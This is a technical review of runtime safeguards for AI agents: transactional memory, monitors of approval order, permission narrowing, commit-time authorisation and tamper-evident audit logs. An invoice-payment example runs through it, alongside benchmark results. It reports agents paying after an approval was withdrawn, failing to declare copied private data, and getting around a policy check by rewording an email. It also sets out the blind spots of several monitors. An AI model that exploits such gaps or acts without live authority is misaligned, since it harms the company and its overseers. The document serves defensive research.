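3. **Conflict.** MemTX looks for a committed record with a different value for the same attribute of the same thing. If their validity periods don't overlap, both may stand. If the other record became final after the agent's transaction began, MemTX rejects the draft as a late write, however much authority its source has. Otherwise, the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user. This check also rejects drafts based on revoked records, and drafts that would show private information to more people.
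4. **Dependencies.** MemTX rejects the draft if any record it derives from, however indirectly, is awaiting withdrawal.

Suppose an agent opens a transaction at nine and tries to save "cap: 50,000" at noon. The third check rejects this because the new cap became final at eleven. The order of the tests within that check matters because, if MemTX compared authority first, an old value from a respected source could override a correction.

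The evidence check is the weakest of the four, because a model can be confident and wrong. Removing this check did not change the success rate when Li and colleagues replayed their test cases from a script.

### The gate on irreversible calls

MemTX blocks an irreversible call, such as a refund or an outgoing email, if any draft outside the transaction's starting snapshot is still pending, including the agent's own. An agent therefore can't draft "48,000 is allowed" and pay before the draft has passed the checks. If the company has marked the transaction as having outside effects, MemTX also requires at least one record in the snapshot to be safe to act on before it allows the call.

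Neither rule requires the records to support this particular action. A record of the vendor's postal address could satisfy the second rule. If "48,000 is allowed" is committed and nobody has withdrawn it, the gate lets the payment through. A company would still need a monitor that compares the amount with the current cap at the moment of payment.

### Repair after a retraction

If someone revokes a committed record, or a transaction fails, MemTX follows the links to everything derived from the withdrawn record. It revokes derived beliefs and quarantines summaries, profiles and shared copies so that an agent can rebuild them from the remaining sources. It logs reversible actions as needing to be undone, but does not undo them itself, and records irreversible actions as "leaked".

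In the invoice example, revoking the old cap would remove C1 and C2 and quarantine the weekly summary. But Li and colleagues name only revocation and failed transactions as triggers for this repair, not replacing a record with a newer value. By their description, saving the new cap would mark the old one as superseded but leave "48,000 is allowed" in place. The company would have to revoke the old cap explicitly or make every replacement trigger the same repair.

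### How well MemTX worked

Li and colleagues wrote 90 test cases because no existing test covered these failures. Sixty are traps, such as a late write or an agent's attempt to share a private record. The other 30 are legitimate tasks, so a system can't score well by blocking everything. They compared MemTX with eight alternatives, which were their own versions of five published systems and three of those same systems with one feature of MemTX added. They then built 56 harder cases that combine several problems, 40 of them traps.

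| Model | MemTX, 90 cases | Best alternative | MemTX, 56 harder cases | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 44.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% |

On GPT-5.5, the strongest of the five models, MemTX solved two fewer of the 90 cases than the best alternative, a statistical tie. That alternative was a version of Cordon extended with MemTX's chain of withdrawals. Cordon wraps agents' outside actions in transactions. But in 24 refund scenarios, MemTX never let an agent act on a wrong value with any of the models, while the extended Cordon let agents using GPT-5.5 do so in a quarter of the scenarios.

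The suite somewhat favours MemTX, because its designers wrote the cases around failures that MemTX addresses. In the harder set, they designed each family of traps to require one component of MemTX. The results are good evidence that these components work against the failures they target, but not of how often such failures occur in companies.

Only some of MemTX's features made a measurable difference. Letting agents read raw drafts reduced success in the scripted runs from 80% to 68.9%, but all the stricter reading levels produced identical results. Checking for conflicts, passing on the restrictions of source records, and withdrawing derived records each added about 11 percentage points in the main test. MemTX used up to 14% more tokens than the alternatives on three of the models and took about as long.

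The main experiments also used only the weaker form of the gate. Li and colleagues ran the models in low- and medium-risk transactions, where the rule about pending drafts applies but the rule requiring a record that is safe to act on does not. In additional runs, they put every transaction in the highest risk category. When the memory contained records that were safe to act on, results barely changed for the four models that had done well on the harder cases. When it contained no such records, MemTX solved 13 to 17 fewer of the 56 harder cases, because agents could no longer see most of their records.

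### What 5.5 million checked states prove

Li and colleagues also checked every state that MemTX's program could reach within fixed limits. In each state, they tested whether the gate had followed its rules and whether each retraction had reached every record linked to the withdrawn one. They found no violations in 5,530,160 states. During development, the checks exposed a bug that left some derived records in place after a failed transaction.

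The limits were four records, three simultaneous transactions, ten steps, two of the four risk categories and two of the six record types. Another 10,000 random runs covered all the categories and types. This makes a simple error in the program unlikely, but does not prove that larger memories are free of errors.

The check also doesn't verify the records themselves, so it can't establish that a committed belief is true, that an agent declared all its sources, or that anyone undid an action MemTX had listed for reversal. A false cap from a trusted source could pass through all of those states without causing a violation.

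### Redoing three tasks instead of eighteen

MATRIX, the system that ties tasks to evidence, starts a repair when a new version of a rule or fact arrives, so nobody has to revoke the old one separately. It follows the recorded links from the old version, marks the dependent decisions, tasks and receipts as stale, and issues replacement tasks.

Salas tested this on the six tasks for taking on a new vendor. After the agent had carried out all six, but before the work was closed, a new privacy rule changed the evidence required for the data processing agreement. In each of three runs, MATRIX repeated only that task and kept the other five receipts. The comparison system had no record of dependencies, so it repeated all six tasks each time. Both systems ended every run with work that met the new rule.

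The saving follows from the links, which Salas supplied along with notice of the change. He tested one change to one process, so the ratio of six to one is weak evidence about other work. If a rule affected five of the six tasks, MATRIX would avoid redoing only one. If the link to the data processing agreement had been missing, MATRIX would have left the outdated receipt in place, while the comparison system would still have replaced it. Salas recommends redoing everything when the links are unavailable, which is safe for collecting documents but not for sending payments.

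### Several agents at once

Khan has developed two approaches for agents that work at the same time. One, described in *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), is a server that stores shared items and logs which version of each item it has sent to each agent. When an agent saves its work, the server checks that every item in the agent's log is still current. If one has changed, the server rejects the save, and the agent has to read the item again and redo its work.

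In Khan's example, four agents are fixing a software bug. Two of them read a description of the database that specifies PostgreSQL, and a third then changes it to SQLite. Without the check, the two agents would finish their work for the wrong database and nobody would see an error. The S-Bus server rejects both agents' saves. The agents don't have to declare what they read, because the server records what it sends them.

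Khan tested S-Bus with groups of four agents designing data systems. Without the check, 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated version of another agent's work, which shows how common stale reads can be when agents work in parallel. With the check, none of the 638 saves did, as the rule guarantees.

The server can log only what agents fetch from it. In one experiment, agents had fetched only 26.1% of the items they used in the same step, and most of the rest came from earlier in the conversation. The log keeps those earlier fetches, which greatly improves its coverage, but Khan still estimates that it captures less than 70% of what agents use. S-Bus also assumes that agents honestly report which versions they have read.

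Agents that work from up-to-date data can still contradict one another. When all the agents wrote to a single shared text, a language model judge found contradictions in every result with S-Bus and in 85.6% of results without it. S-Bus did worse because it kept every agent's contribution, including those that conflicted, whereas agents without it overwrote one another. When each agent had its own text, the judge found the results coherent even if the agents had used stale data. S-Bus guarantees that versions match, but this may not improve the work.

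Khan's work on verified concurrency covers more kinds of failure. It treats each piece of an agent's work as a read, a period of generation and a write. Agent i's work is stale if another agent j changes something that i has read before i finishes:

```
read_time(i) < write_time(j) < write_time(i)
and the value that i read ≠ the value that j wrote
```

Preventing this is the first of four levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

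| Level | What it adds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | No agent finishes work based on a value that another has changed | Three working systems, one of which makes an exception for work that writes nothing |
| L2 | No work survives if it relied on work that was later withdrawn | Verified code, and no failures in 120 live sessions with a withdrawal |
| L3 | Outside effects happen in the intended order | Verified code, tested only in constructed runs |
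| L4 | No agent calls a tool that disappeared while it was working | Verified code, tested only in constructed runs |

S-Bus provides something close to L1 for the items in its log. It doesn't handle the case L2 covers, where someone withdraws a premise after the agent has saved its work. In the invoice example, S-Bus would stop an agent from saving "48,000 is allowed" after the cap had fallen. If the agent had saved that conclusion before the cap fell, only L2 or a repair like MemTX's could remove it, and only if the old cap counted as withdrawn.

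These guarantees add less overhead than one might expect. Checking for changes at the end used about 8% more tokens in one of Khan's workloads. Locking the data so that other agents had to wait cost up to 1.6 times as much as running without protection with GPT-4o, and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A stale read does not always matter. Khan's definition assumes that a different input would have led to a different result, but a model might have written the same thing anyway. In Khan's tests, fresh data changed the agent's decision in 0% to 100% of flagged cases, depending on the agent's role. For a payment, the check is still worth repeating every time, since comparing 48,000 with the current cap takes almost no effort.

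### Contradictions in ordinary language

MemTX can easily detect that "cap: 50,000" and "cap: 45,000" conflict, because both give a value for the same attribute of the same order. But suppose an agent saves a note from purchasing that reads "Please keep this order below what we paid last year." If last year's total was 45,000, the note contradicts the 50,000 cap without mentioning a cap or a number. To detect this, a program has to interpret the note as a limit, find last year's total and compare it with the cap.

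Two records can also seem to conflict when both are right. One may give a cap of 50,000 and another a cap of 59,500 because the second includes tax. If one agent files the number under "cap" and another under "spending limit", a check that compares records by attribute won't match them.

Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, compare agents' shared memory with the memory of a computer chip. Engineers have precise rules for the order in which a chip's processors see one another's changes. But agents' memories hold evidence, plans and tool results that depend on one another in ways nobody has declared. Whether two entries conflict can depend on their meaning and on the state of the world outside the memory.

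It seems best to keep the facts that important actions depend on, such as caps, accounts and approvals, in fixed fields, each with one agreed name. A language model can search the remaining notes for possible conflicts and pass any it finds to a person.

### Derivations that nobody recorded

Every method of repair depends on links between records. Suppose the agent writes "Invoice checked, ready to pay" in a handover note without recording that the note derives from C2. When the cap falls, the repair removes C2 but leaves the note, which the next agent may act on.

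This happened in one family of Li and colleagues' harder tests, in which an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on the summary. All five models failed every case in this family with all nine systems, including MemTX. GPT-5.5 copied the information without declaring where it came from, so MemTX had no link to check.

Recording links automatically would help. A company could treat everything an agent has read as a possible source of everything it writes afterwards, much as S-Bus does when it checks a save. But this would bring back label creep, and lowering one cap could invalidate a week of unrelated work. As a compromise, the company could immediately withdraw records with a declared link and only flag the others for review before anyone acts on them.

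Retrying can also let outdated values through. In some of the harder cases, MemTX correctly rejected a late write, but the agent tried again in a new transaction. That transaction's starting snapshot included the correction, so the old value no longer counted as late. MemTX then compared authority, and the old value could win. With three of the five models, none of the systems stopped any of the outdated values in these cases. S-Bus makes an agent read the new version before it saves again, but can't make the model use it, so an agent could fetch the new cap and still resubmit its old conclusion.

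Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Memory*, tested how much this kind of missing evidence matters. They took 398 pairs of runs in which one run fulfilled a duty, such as cancelling an order after its approval was revoked, and the other did not. They then removed one kind of evidence from each pair, for example whether the agent had received a message or whether a repair had lasted until the deadline. In 328 pairs, the two records became identical, so no reviewer could tell from them which agent had complied. A log that shows the corrected cap therefore does not prove that the paying agent received it.

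Their system, CAVERT, uses language models to reconstruct such connections from logs, then applies fixed rules to decide whether the agent violated a duty, did not violate it, or left too little evidence to tell. It was right in 87.1% of 720 runs, compared with 80.6% for a language model that received the duties and judged the runs directly. A version that can block an action until the agent reads the current state scored 8.75 percentage points higher than MemTX in Yu and colleagues' own comparison. When they removed much of the evidence from the logs, CAVERT reported no violation in 25 of the 76 cases where it should have reported too little evidence to tell.

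## Enforcing the order of steps, approvals and permissions that expire

Whether an agent may act can depend on what has already happened and in what order, so up-to-date records are not always enough to decide it. Suppose the manager approves the invoice, then withdraws her approval, and the agent then pays. The company's permissions allow each step on its own, since managers may approve and withdraw approval and the agent may use the payment tool. But paying after the withdrawal breaks a rule, while paying before it would not have.

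A series of individually permitted steps can also produce a result that nobody authorised. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, describe an assistant that can access a user's calendar, email and messages. The user asks it only to find free slots in her calendar. It reads the calendar, searches her email for context, notices a conflict and sends a message to reschedule. The company's permissions cover every call, but the user's request covered only the first. A monitor that checks one call at a time detects no violation.

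### Writing a rule about history

The rule for the invoice is that every payment must follow an approval that nobody has withdrawn since. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, expresses it like this:

```
G( pay → ( (not revoked) S approved ) )
```

G means "at every step", the arrow means "if ... then", and S means "since". The whole formula means that at every step, if the agent pays, then someone has approved the payment and nobody has withdrawn the approval since.

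A monitor does not need to search the whole history to check this. It can keep a single yes-or-no value, which starts at "no" and changes with each event:

```
stands(now) = approved(now) or ( stands(before) and not revoked(now) )
```

Here is the rule on a run of five events:

| Step | Event | Does an approval stand? | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads the invoice | No | Allows |
| 2 | Manager approves the payment | Yes | Records |
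| 3 | Agent looks up account A | Yes | Allows |
| 4 | Manager withdraws the approval | No | Records |
| 5 | Agent proposes to pay | No | Blocks |

A simpler rule requiring only that an approval happened at some earlier point would have allowed the payment because of step 2. The "since" rule is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it by stopping the agent.

The formula leaves out some practical details. The monitor needs a separate value for each invoice, or an approval for one would cover them all. An approval also remains valid after the payment, so the agent could pay twice unless the company makes each payment cancel its approval. If approvals expire, the monitor must also switch the value to "no" on the expiry date.

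The monitor also has to detect step 4, when the manager withdraws her approval in the company's approval system. A monitor that checks only the agent's tool calls would miss the withdrawal and allow the payment.

### AgentSpec: a trigger, a condition and an action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for rules that fire on a particular event. A rule for the invoice might be:

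```
rule @payment_needs_approval
trigger pay
check !approval_stands
enforce stop
end
```

AgentSpec checks for events before an action, after its result returns, and when the agent finishes. If the condition holds, it can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a preset action, or have a language model reconsider the plan. The language has no word for "before" or "since", so the company would have to program "approval_stands" itself, for example with the update rule above or by querying the approval system.

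Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. They gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The rules flagged 333 of the 364 programs that the agent tried to run, excluding two categories in which the code turned out not to contain the intended flaw. Reviewers then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. With the rules in place, a household robot stopped carrying out any hazardous instructions, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A driving system obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios.

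The researchers wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the high scores mostly show that AgentSpec can block hazards that someone has anticipated. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Evaluating the conditions took less than three milliseconds on average, compared with 25 seconds for a typical run of the code agent. The three-millisecond figure excludes time spent waiting for a user or another model.

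### AGENT-C: checking order while the model writes the call

AGENT-C has built-in terms for specifying the sequence of steps. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, give the example of a shop assistant that must identify a customer before opening an order. Their rule checks that the identification has already succeeded and that the order belongs to the person identified. Other rules can require a later step, such as closing every file after opening it. If the agent tries to finish before completing a required later step, AGENT-C ends the session with an error.

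AGENT-C keeps a list of past calls with their inputs and outputs, and can query the current state of the tools. When the model writes a new call, AGENT-C adds it to the list and translates the list and the rules into logic. A solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy logical formulas, then determines whether the run could still end without a violation. If not, AGENT-C discards the call before any tool runs and has the model write another. With open models, it can go back to an earlier point in the text, but commercial models don't allow the access this requires, so it has to request the whole call again.

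For the invoice, the basic rule would be:

```
Before( pay(invoice = i), True, approve(invoice = j), i == j )
```

This rule requires an earlier approval of the same invoice, and it remains satisfied even if a manager later withdraws that approval. The company could add a query to the approval system, but AGENT-C assumes that no other process changes the state it queries. That assumption fails if the manager withdraws her approval just after the query.

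The tests used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial cases to each set, in which a user tries to get the agent to break the policy. The retail results were:

| Model and safeguard | Kept to the policy | Completed the task within the policy | Caused the intended harm, adversarial cases |
|---|---|---|---|
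| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AGENT-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, AGENT-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5, none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, AGENT-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |

The perfect policy scores are expected, because the system allows only calls that satisfy the rules. The higher completion rates are more informative, because they show that agents often found a permitted way to continue. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, which gives no credit for tasks completed in breach of the policy. With Qwen3-32B, however, AGENT-C completed fewer airline tasks than AgentSpec (35.8% versus 38.7%). Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison themselves.

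With Qwen3-32B, tasks took an average of 480 seconds under AGENT-C, 409 under AgentSpec and 333 with no safeguard. AGENT-C's overhead is therefore much larger than the few milliseconds reported for AgentSpec's conditions, partly because the model has to rewrite rejected calls.

In the experiment, some policies require the customer's explicit consent, which the agent records by calling a tool named "action_confirmed". A rule that checks for this call can verify that the agent recorded consent, but not that the customer gave it, which would be a weakness in a real company. For the invoice, the approval should therefore come from the approval system rather than from the agent.

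### Path policies: the steps so far and the next one

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a general form for rules of this kind. Each policy is a function with four inputs:

```
π( A, P, s*, Σ )  →  a number from 0 to 1
```

A is the agent's identity, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s* is the step it proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that s* would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case where the result depends only on the agent and the type of step.

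The shared record allows a policy to cover several agents. Suppose a bank must keep its advisers and traders apart. An advisory agent reads confidential data about a pending deal, then tries to delegate a task to a trading agent. Neither agent has broken a rule within its own path, but the shared record shows that the advisory agent has read the deal data, so the policy can block the delegation.

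A policy engine combines the results of all the policies into one score:

```
v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)...(1 − πₙ)
```

It then lets the step pass, steers the agent or blocks the step, depending on thresholds the organisation sets. If three policies each return 0.2, the combined score is about 0.49. The formula treats the policies as independent, so two policies that detect the same danger count it twice. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many low scores together can block a step that no single policy would block. They advise first running each new policy in a mode that only records what it would have done.

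The paper presents no experiments. It argues that overhead should be modest because most policies need only a few stored values, such as whether an approval has occurred, but it doesn't measure this. Two of the three authors work for Kyvvu, the company whose product is the reference implementation. In that product, the scores are used as severity ratings because nobody has yet collected the data needed to turn them into probabilities.

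One example policy blocks external actions by high-risk agents unless the path contains a human approval. Like the basic rule in AGENT-C, it ignores withdrawals of approval. The framework can express the "since" rule, but the company would have to write it and send every withdrawal to the engine.

### Consistency checking: permission that can only narrow

Zhang and colleagues designed their check, called RAC, for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Instead of listing forbidden sequences, RAC starts from the permission granted for the task and carries it forward:

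1. The program that controls the agent's tool calls works out what the proposed call would do from trusted information, such as the tool's specification. It ignores the agent's own account of why the call is needed.
2. It finds the earlier step that produced the data the call relies on, and loads the permission that remained after that step.
3. It blocks the call if it exceeds that permission in its action, data, purpose, delegation to others or conditions.
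4. If it allows the call, it stores the permission that remains for later steps, which can be narrower than before but never wider.

In the calendar example, the initial permission covers reading the calendar and finding free slots. RAC allows the first call and blocks the email search, so the assistant never writes the message. A blocked step produces nothing that a later step could use as justification.

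The researchers first built 1,248 test workflows, of which 1,008 contained a step that should be blocked. RAC missed none of these. The best simpler check, which combined a list of allowed tools with a record of the data used so far, missed 509. But the researchers derived the correct answers from the same conditions that RAC enforces, so the comparison mainly tests whether the program matches its specification.

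A second test used 300 workflows planned by a language model given no information about RAC. Zhang and colleagues scored only decisions whose correct answer was clear from the calls. RAC blocked 207 of the 223 forbidden steps it reached (92.8%), while the best simpler check blocked 163 of 237 (68.8%). Neither blocked a permitted step. In a test with a real file server, RAC stopped all nine unsafe steps in a set of 29 before they reached the server. At least 99% of its checks took less than a millisecond.

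The prototype blocks any call whose data comes from more than one earlier step, so it would block the invoice payment, which draws on the register, the purchase order and the approval. Also, the stored permission narrows only when RAC accepts a step. A manager's withdrawal is not one of the agent's steps, so RAC would depend on the ordinary access check to detect it.

### When the approval lapses before the payment

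All four designs check a call before it runs, but time passes between the check and the effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 published security flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the product did. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after a change that should have ended it. For example, if a user approved running a script in OpenClaw, the product would still run it after someone had rewritten its contents.

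He also tested how agents respond when permission changes during a task. Five models worked on 18 tasks with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent had begun, the experiment withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often they completed the task without authority:

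| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The totals for Fable 5 are lower because its provider's safety filter blocked some runs. A notice worked very well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped much less because most models often did not use it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12.

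Judging agents by their results would not reveal the problem. In three tasks from τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro revoked the permission just before the agent's first change. The unprotected agents made the change anyway in 13 of 15 runs, and the benchmark gave all 13 full marks because the database ended up in the expected state.

### Checking again at the commit

Even an agent that checks the approval every time can be too late, since the manager may withdraw it a moment afterwards. Santos-Grueiro therefore puts the final check in the service that makes the change, and makes the check and the change a single step that nothing can interrupt. He calls this commit-time authorisation. It requires five conditions, which for the invoice would be:

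| Condition | For the invoice |
|---|---|
| Live permission | The manager's approval still stands and names this payment |
| Current facts | The purchase order and register entry are the versions she approved |
| Finished dependencies | Any required earlier step, such as a delivery check, is complete |
| Exact match | The vendor, account and amount are those she approved |
| Valid path | Nobody has cancelled this run of the agent |

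A single approval has to meet all five conditions, which is stricter than requiring some approval for each condition. Suppose the manager approves the payment under version 2 of the purchase order. Purchasing then issues version 3, and the director approves the payment under that version but later withdraws her approval. A program that checked each condition separately would find a live approval (the manager's) and an approval for the current order (the director's), so it would allow the payment even though no live approval covers version 3. If the director had not withdrawn her approval, it alone would have been enough.

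When one database holds both the approvals and the payments, it can lock the approval while it writes the payment. Companies often keep them in separate systems. In that case, the approval system can check the approval and issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for that exact payment. The payment system then marks the reservation as used in the same step that records the payment.

Santos-Grueiro compared this with simpler checks in 300 runs:

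| What happens to the approval | Check only the record's version | Check both systems, then write | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn before the check | Goes through | Blocked | Blocked |
| Withdrawn after the check | Goes through | Goes through | Blocked |
| Withdrawn, but another valid approval exists | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The reservation narrows the gap but does not close it. If the manager withdraws approval after the approval system has issued the reservation, the payment can still go through until the reservation expires. A short lifetime limits this risk but can block legitimate work. In one test with a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, almost no changes went through, because the program making the requests took about 340 milliseconds to use each reservation.

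The final check adds little delay. His program, CommitGate, took on average less than a millisecond longer than a simpler authorisation program, in a process that took about 50 milliseconds. A bigger problem arises when many workers try to change the same record. When 16 tried at once, only one succeeded, because its change created a new version that the other approvals did not cover. The check was also too strict in some tests, refusing a change because someone had edited an unrelated field of the same record. A company can reduce these false blocks by tying each approval only to the facts it depends on.

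### Services that cannot roll back

The guarantee holds only if the service that makes the change also performs the final check. A company can build this into its own payment system, but it usually can't make its bank check the manager's approval at the moment the bank books a transfer. The company's last chance to check is just before it sends the order. If the manager withdraws approval a second later, the company can't undo the transfer and has to ask for the money back. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee also excludes information that has already been disclosed, such as the contents of a sent email.

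The practical solution is to treat the last step the company controls as the commit. For the invoice, this could be when the payment system releases the order to the bank. The system checks the approval in the same step as the release, and the manager's screen should show that withdrawing her approval after this point is only a request to recall the money. For large payments, the company could also hold orders for an hour before release, which gives people time to change their minds, provided the system checks the approval at the end of the hour.

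### What a refusal does to the agent

A refusal in the middle of a task leaves the earlier steps in place. The agent may already have told the vendor the money is coming, or set aside part of the budget. Blocking the payment is still right, but someone has to correct the message and release the budget. Kaptein and colleagues also point out that restrictions can push an agent onto a path nobody anticipated.

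How the agent should respond depends on why the monitor refused. In Santos-Grueiro's service tests, each model faced 108 protected runs in which something changed. In 66 of them, the permission was gone and nothing replaced it, so the agent had to stop. In the other 42, the agent could continue in a permitted way, for example by reading the new version of a record or finishing an earlier step. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30 of these 42 runs, Fable 5 in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet 5.5 in 16 and Qwen in nine.

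An approved fallback can help agents continue after an action is refused. In another test, agents fixed bugs in a software library and then tried to publish the result, but the approval for public release had been withdrawn without notice. The approval check blocked all 12 attempts by the three strongest models. In 11 cases, they then published to a separate test environment, which the instructions had named as a fallback and which had its own approval. In the other case, the model stopped. Without the approval check, all 12 public releases went through, and the code passed its tests every time.

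The designs differ in how much help they give a blocked agent. AGENT-C asks the model for another call and, after a set number of failures, gives it an error message listing possible reasons. In Kaptein and colleagues' framework, steering pauses the task and saves its state. The engine can then give the agent a hint or ask a person for approval before the task resumes. *SARC* (2026), a related framework, queues escalated cases, taking into account how long an action can still be reversed.

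A refusal to pay the invoice should name the condition that failed. If the order has a new version, the agent can read it, recalculate and ask the manager for a new approval. If the manager has withdrawn her approval, the agent should not send the payment and should tell the clerk. It should not ask one manager after another until somebody agrees, so the company also needs a rule about who may replace a withdrawn approval.

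## Making records that outsiders can verify

Suppose the vendor disputes the payment a year later, and an outside auditor asks whether the manager's approval was still in effect when the company paid. The company can produce a log from its payment system, but it also runs that system, so the auditor can't tell whether an administrator has changed the log since. Records for outsiders have to be reliable even when the company has a reason to alter them.

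### What an auditor has to reconstruct

For each action, the auditor needs to know which agent acted, for whom, under which version of the rules, on what inputs and with what effect. For the invoice, a sufficient entry might look like this:

```
Actor        payingAgent, software version 3.1
On behalf of accounts department, task set by clerk K
Rules        payment policy v12
Inputs       register entry v7, purchase order v2, invoice, approval 881
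Decision     allowed by the monitor
Effect       bank booked 48,000 euros to account A
```

Ordinary logs often record little more than the final action. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) point out in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that a log entry such as "payment executed" does not link the payment to what the user wanted, who approved it or who delegated the task.

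Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, a position paper, name five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict:

| Condition | Auditor's question | How the invoice record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log lists a pay call but omits the account |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier attempt that the monitor blocked |
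| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | The log omits the version of the payment policy |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the paying agent but not whoever gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can we trust the record? | An administrator can edit the log without leaving a trace |

Whether an action was acceptable can depend on what happened before it. In one of their examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the email, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the final email, the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent it normally or got around the check by rewording it.

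An auditor may also find that a rule is undecidable, because the record does not contain enough to show either compliance or a violation. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from all the relevant entries, the rule is undecidable however many events the record contains. So if the approval system does not log withdrawals, the auditor can never establish that the manager's approval still stood. A company should therefore work out from its rules which fields each one needs.

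The record should also include refusals, because a log of successes alone cannot show that the monitor ever stopped anything. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) proposes a format with one record, or capsule, for every action, including those that a check blocked or that timed out. The format also distinguishes sending an action from observing its result, so a producer cannot present a payment order as a completed payment.

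### Chaining the entries

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, often called a digest. Even a small change to the data gives a different code, and for a good function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

```
h(i) = H( h(i-1), e(i) )
```

Here e(i) is entry number i and H is the hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). Suppose a log has three entries, with invented codes in place of real 32-byte hashes:

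| i | Entry e(i) | Hash h(i) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager approves 40,000 euros | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Agent pays 48,000 euros to account A | b7c0 |
| 3 | Clerk reports that the payment exceeds the approval | 92de |

An administrator wants to hide the mistake and changes entry 1 to 48,000. Its hash is now e518, which does not match the stored 3fa1, so anyone who recalculates the chain will notice the change. But a careful administrator would also recalculate all three hashes, which would make the chain consistent again.

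Digital signatures make it harder for an administrator to change records and replace their hashes undetected. Creating a signature requires a private key, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a separate logging service signs every hash with a key that neither the agent nor the administrator can use, the administrator cannot sign the new hashes.

The administrator could instead delete entry 3. The first two entries would still form a valid chain with valid signatures, so nobody could detect the deletion unless someone else held the latest hash, 92de. If the agent makes a second payment through a browser that nobody monitors, there is no entry to check.

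| What happens | Hash chain alone | Signed chain | Signed chain, and the auditor holds h(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits entry 1 | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone edits entry 1 and recalculates the hashes | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Someone deletes entry 3 | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| An event never enters the log | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The middle column assumes that the person tampering with the log cannot use the signing key. Managers who control the key can rewrite and re-sign the whole log, and only the hash held outside the company will expose the change. That hash protects only the entries it covers, so if the company sends the auditor the latest hash every night, someone with the key can still rewrite that day's entries before the company sends the next one.

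Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of records on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A company could meet their description of the highest level and still lose the end of its log without anyone noticing, so it matters who else holds the latest hash.

To find an event that never entered the log, an auditor needs a second record that someone else keeps. The bank's statement lists every transfer, so the browser payment appears there as a transfer with no matching log entry. The company can also have the monitor log every call that passes through it before letting the call run. For longer stretches of work, Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase. Without these markers, an auditor can't tell whether an approval step never happened or nobody recorded it.

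### What each technique proves

| Technique | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who vouched for the record, or at least whose key signed it | Whether the record is true |
| Transparency log | That nobody has changed the record since its registration | Whether it was true when registered |
| Hardware attestation | Which program ran | Whether the program and its data were correct |
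| Rerunning the model | Whether the model can produce this output again | Why it produced the output the first time |

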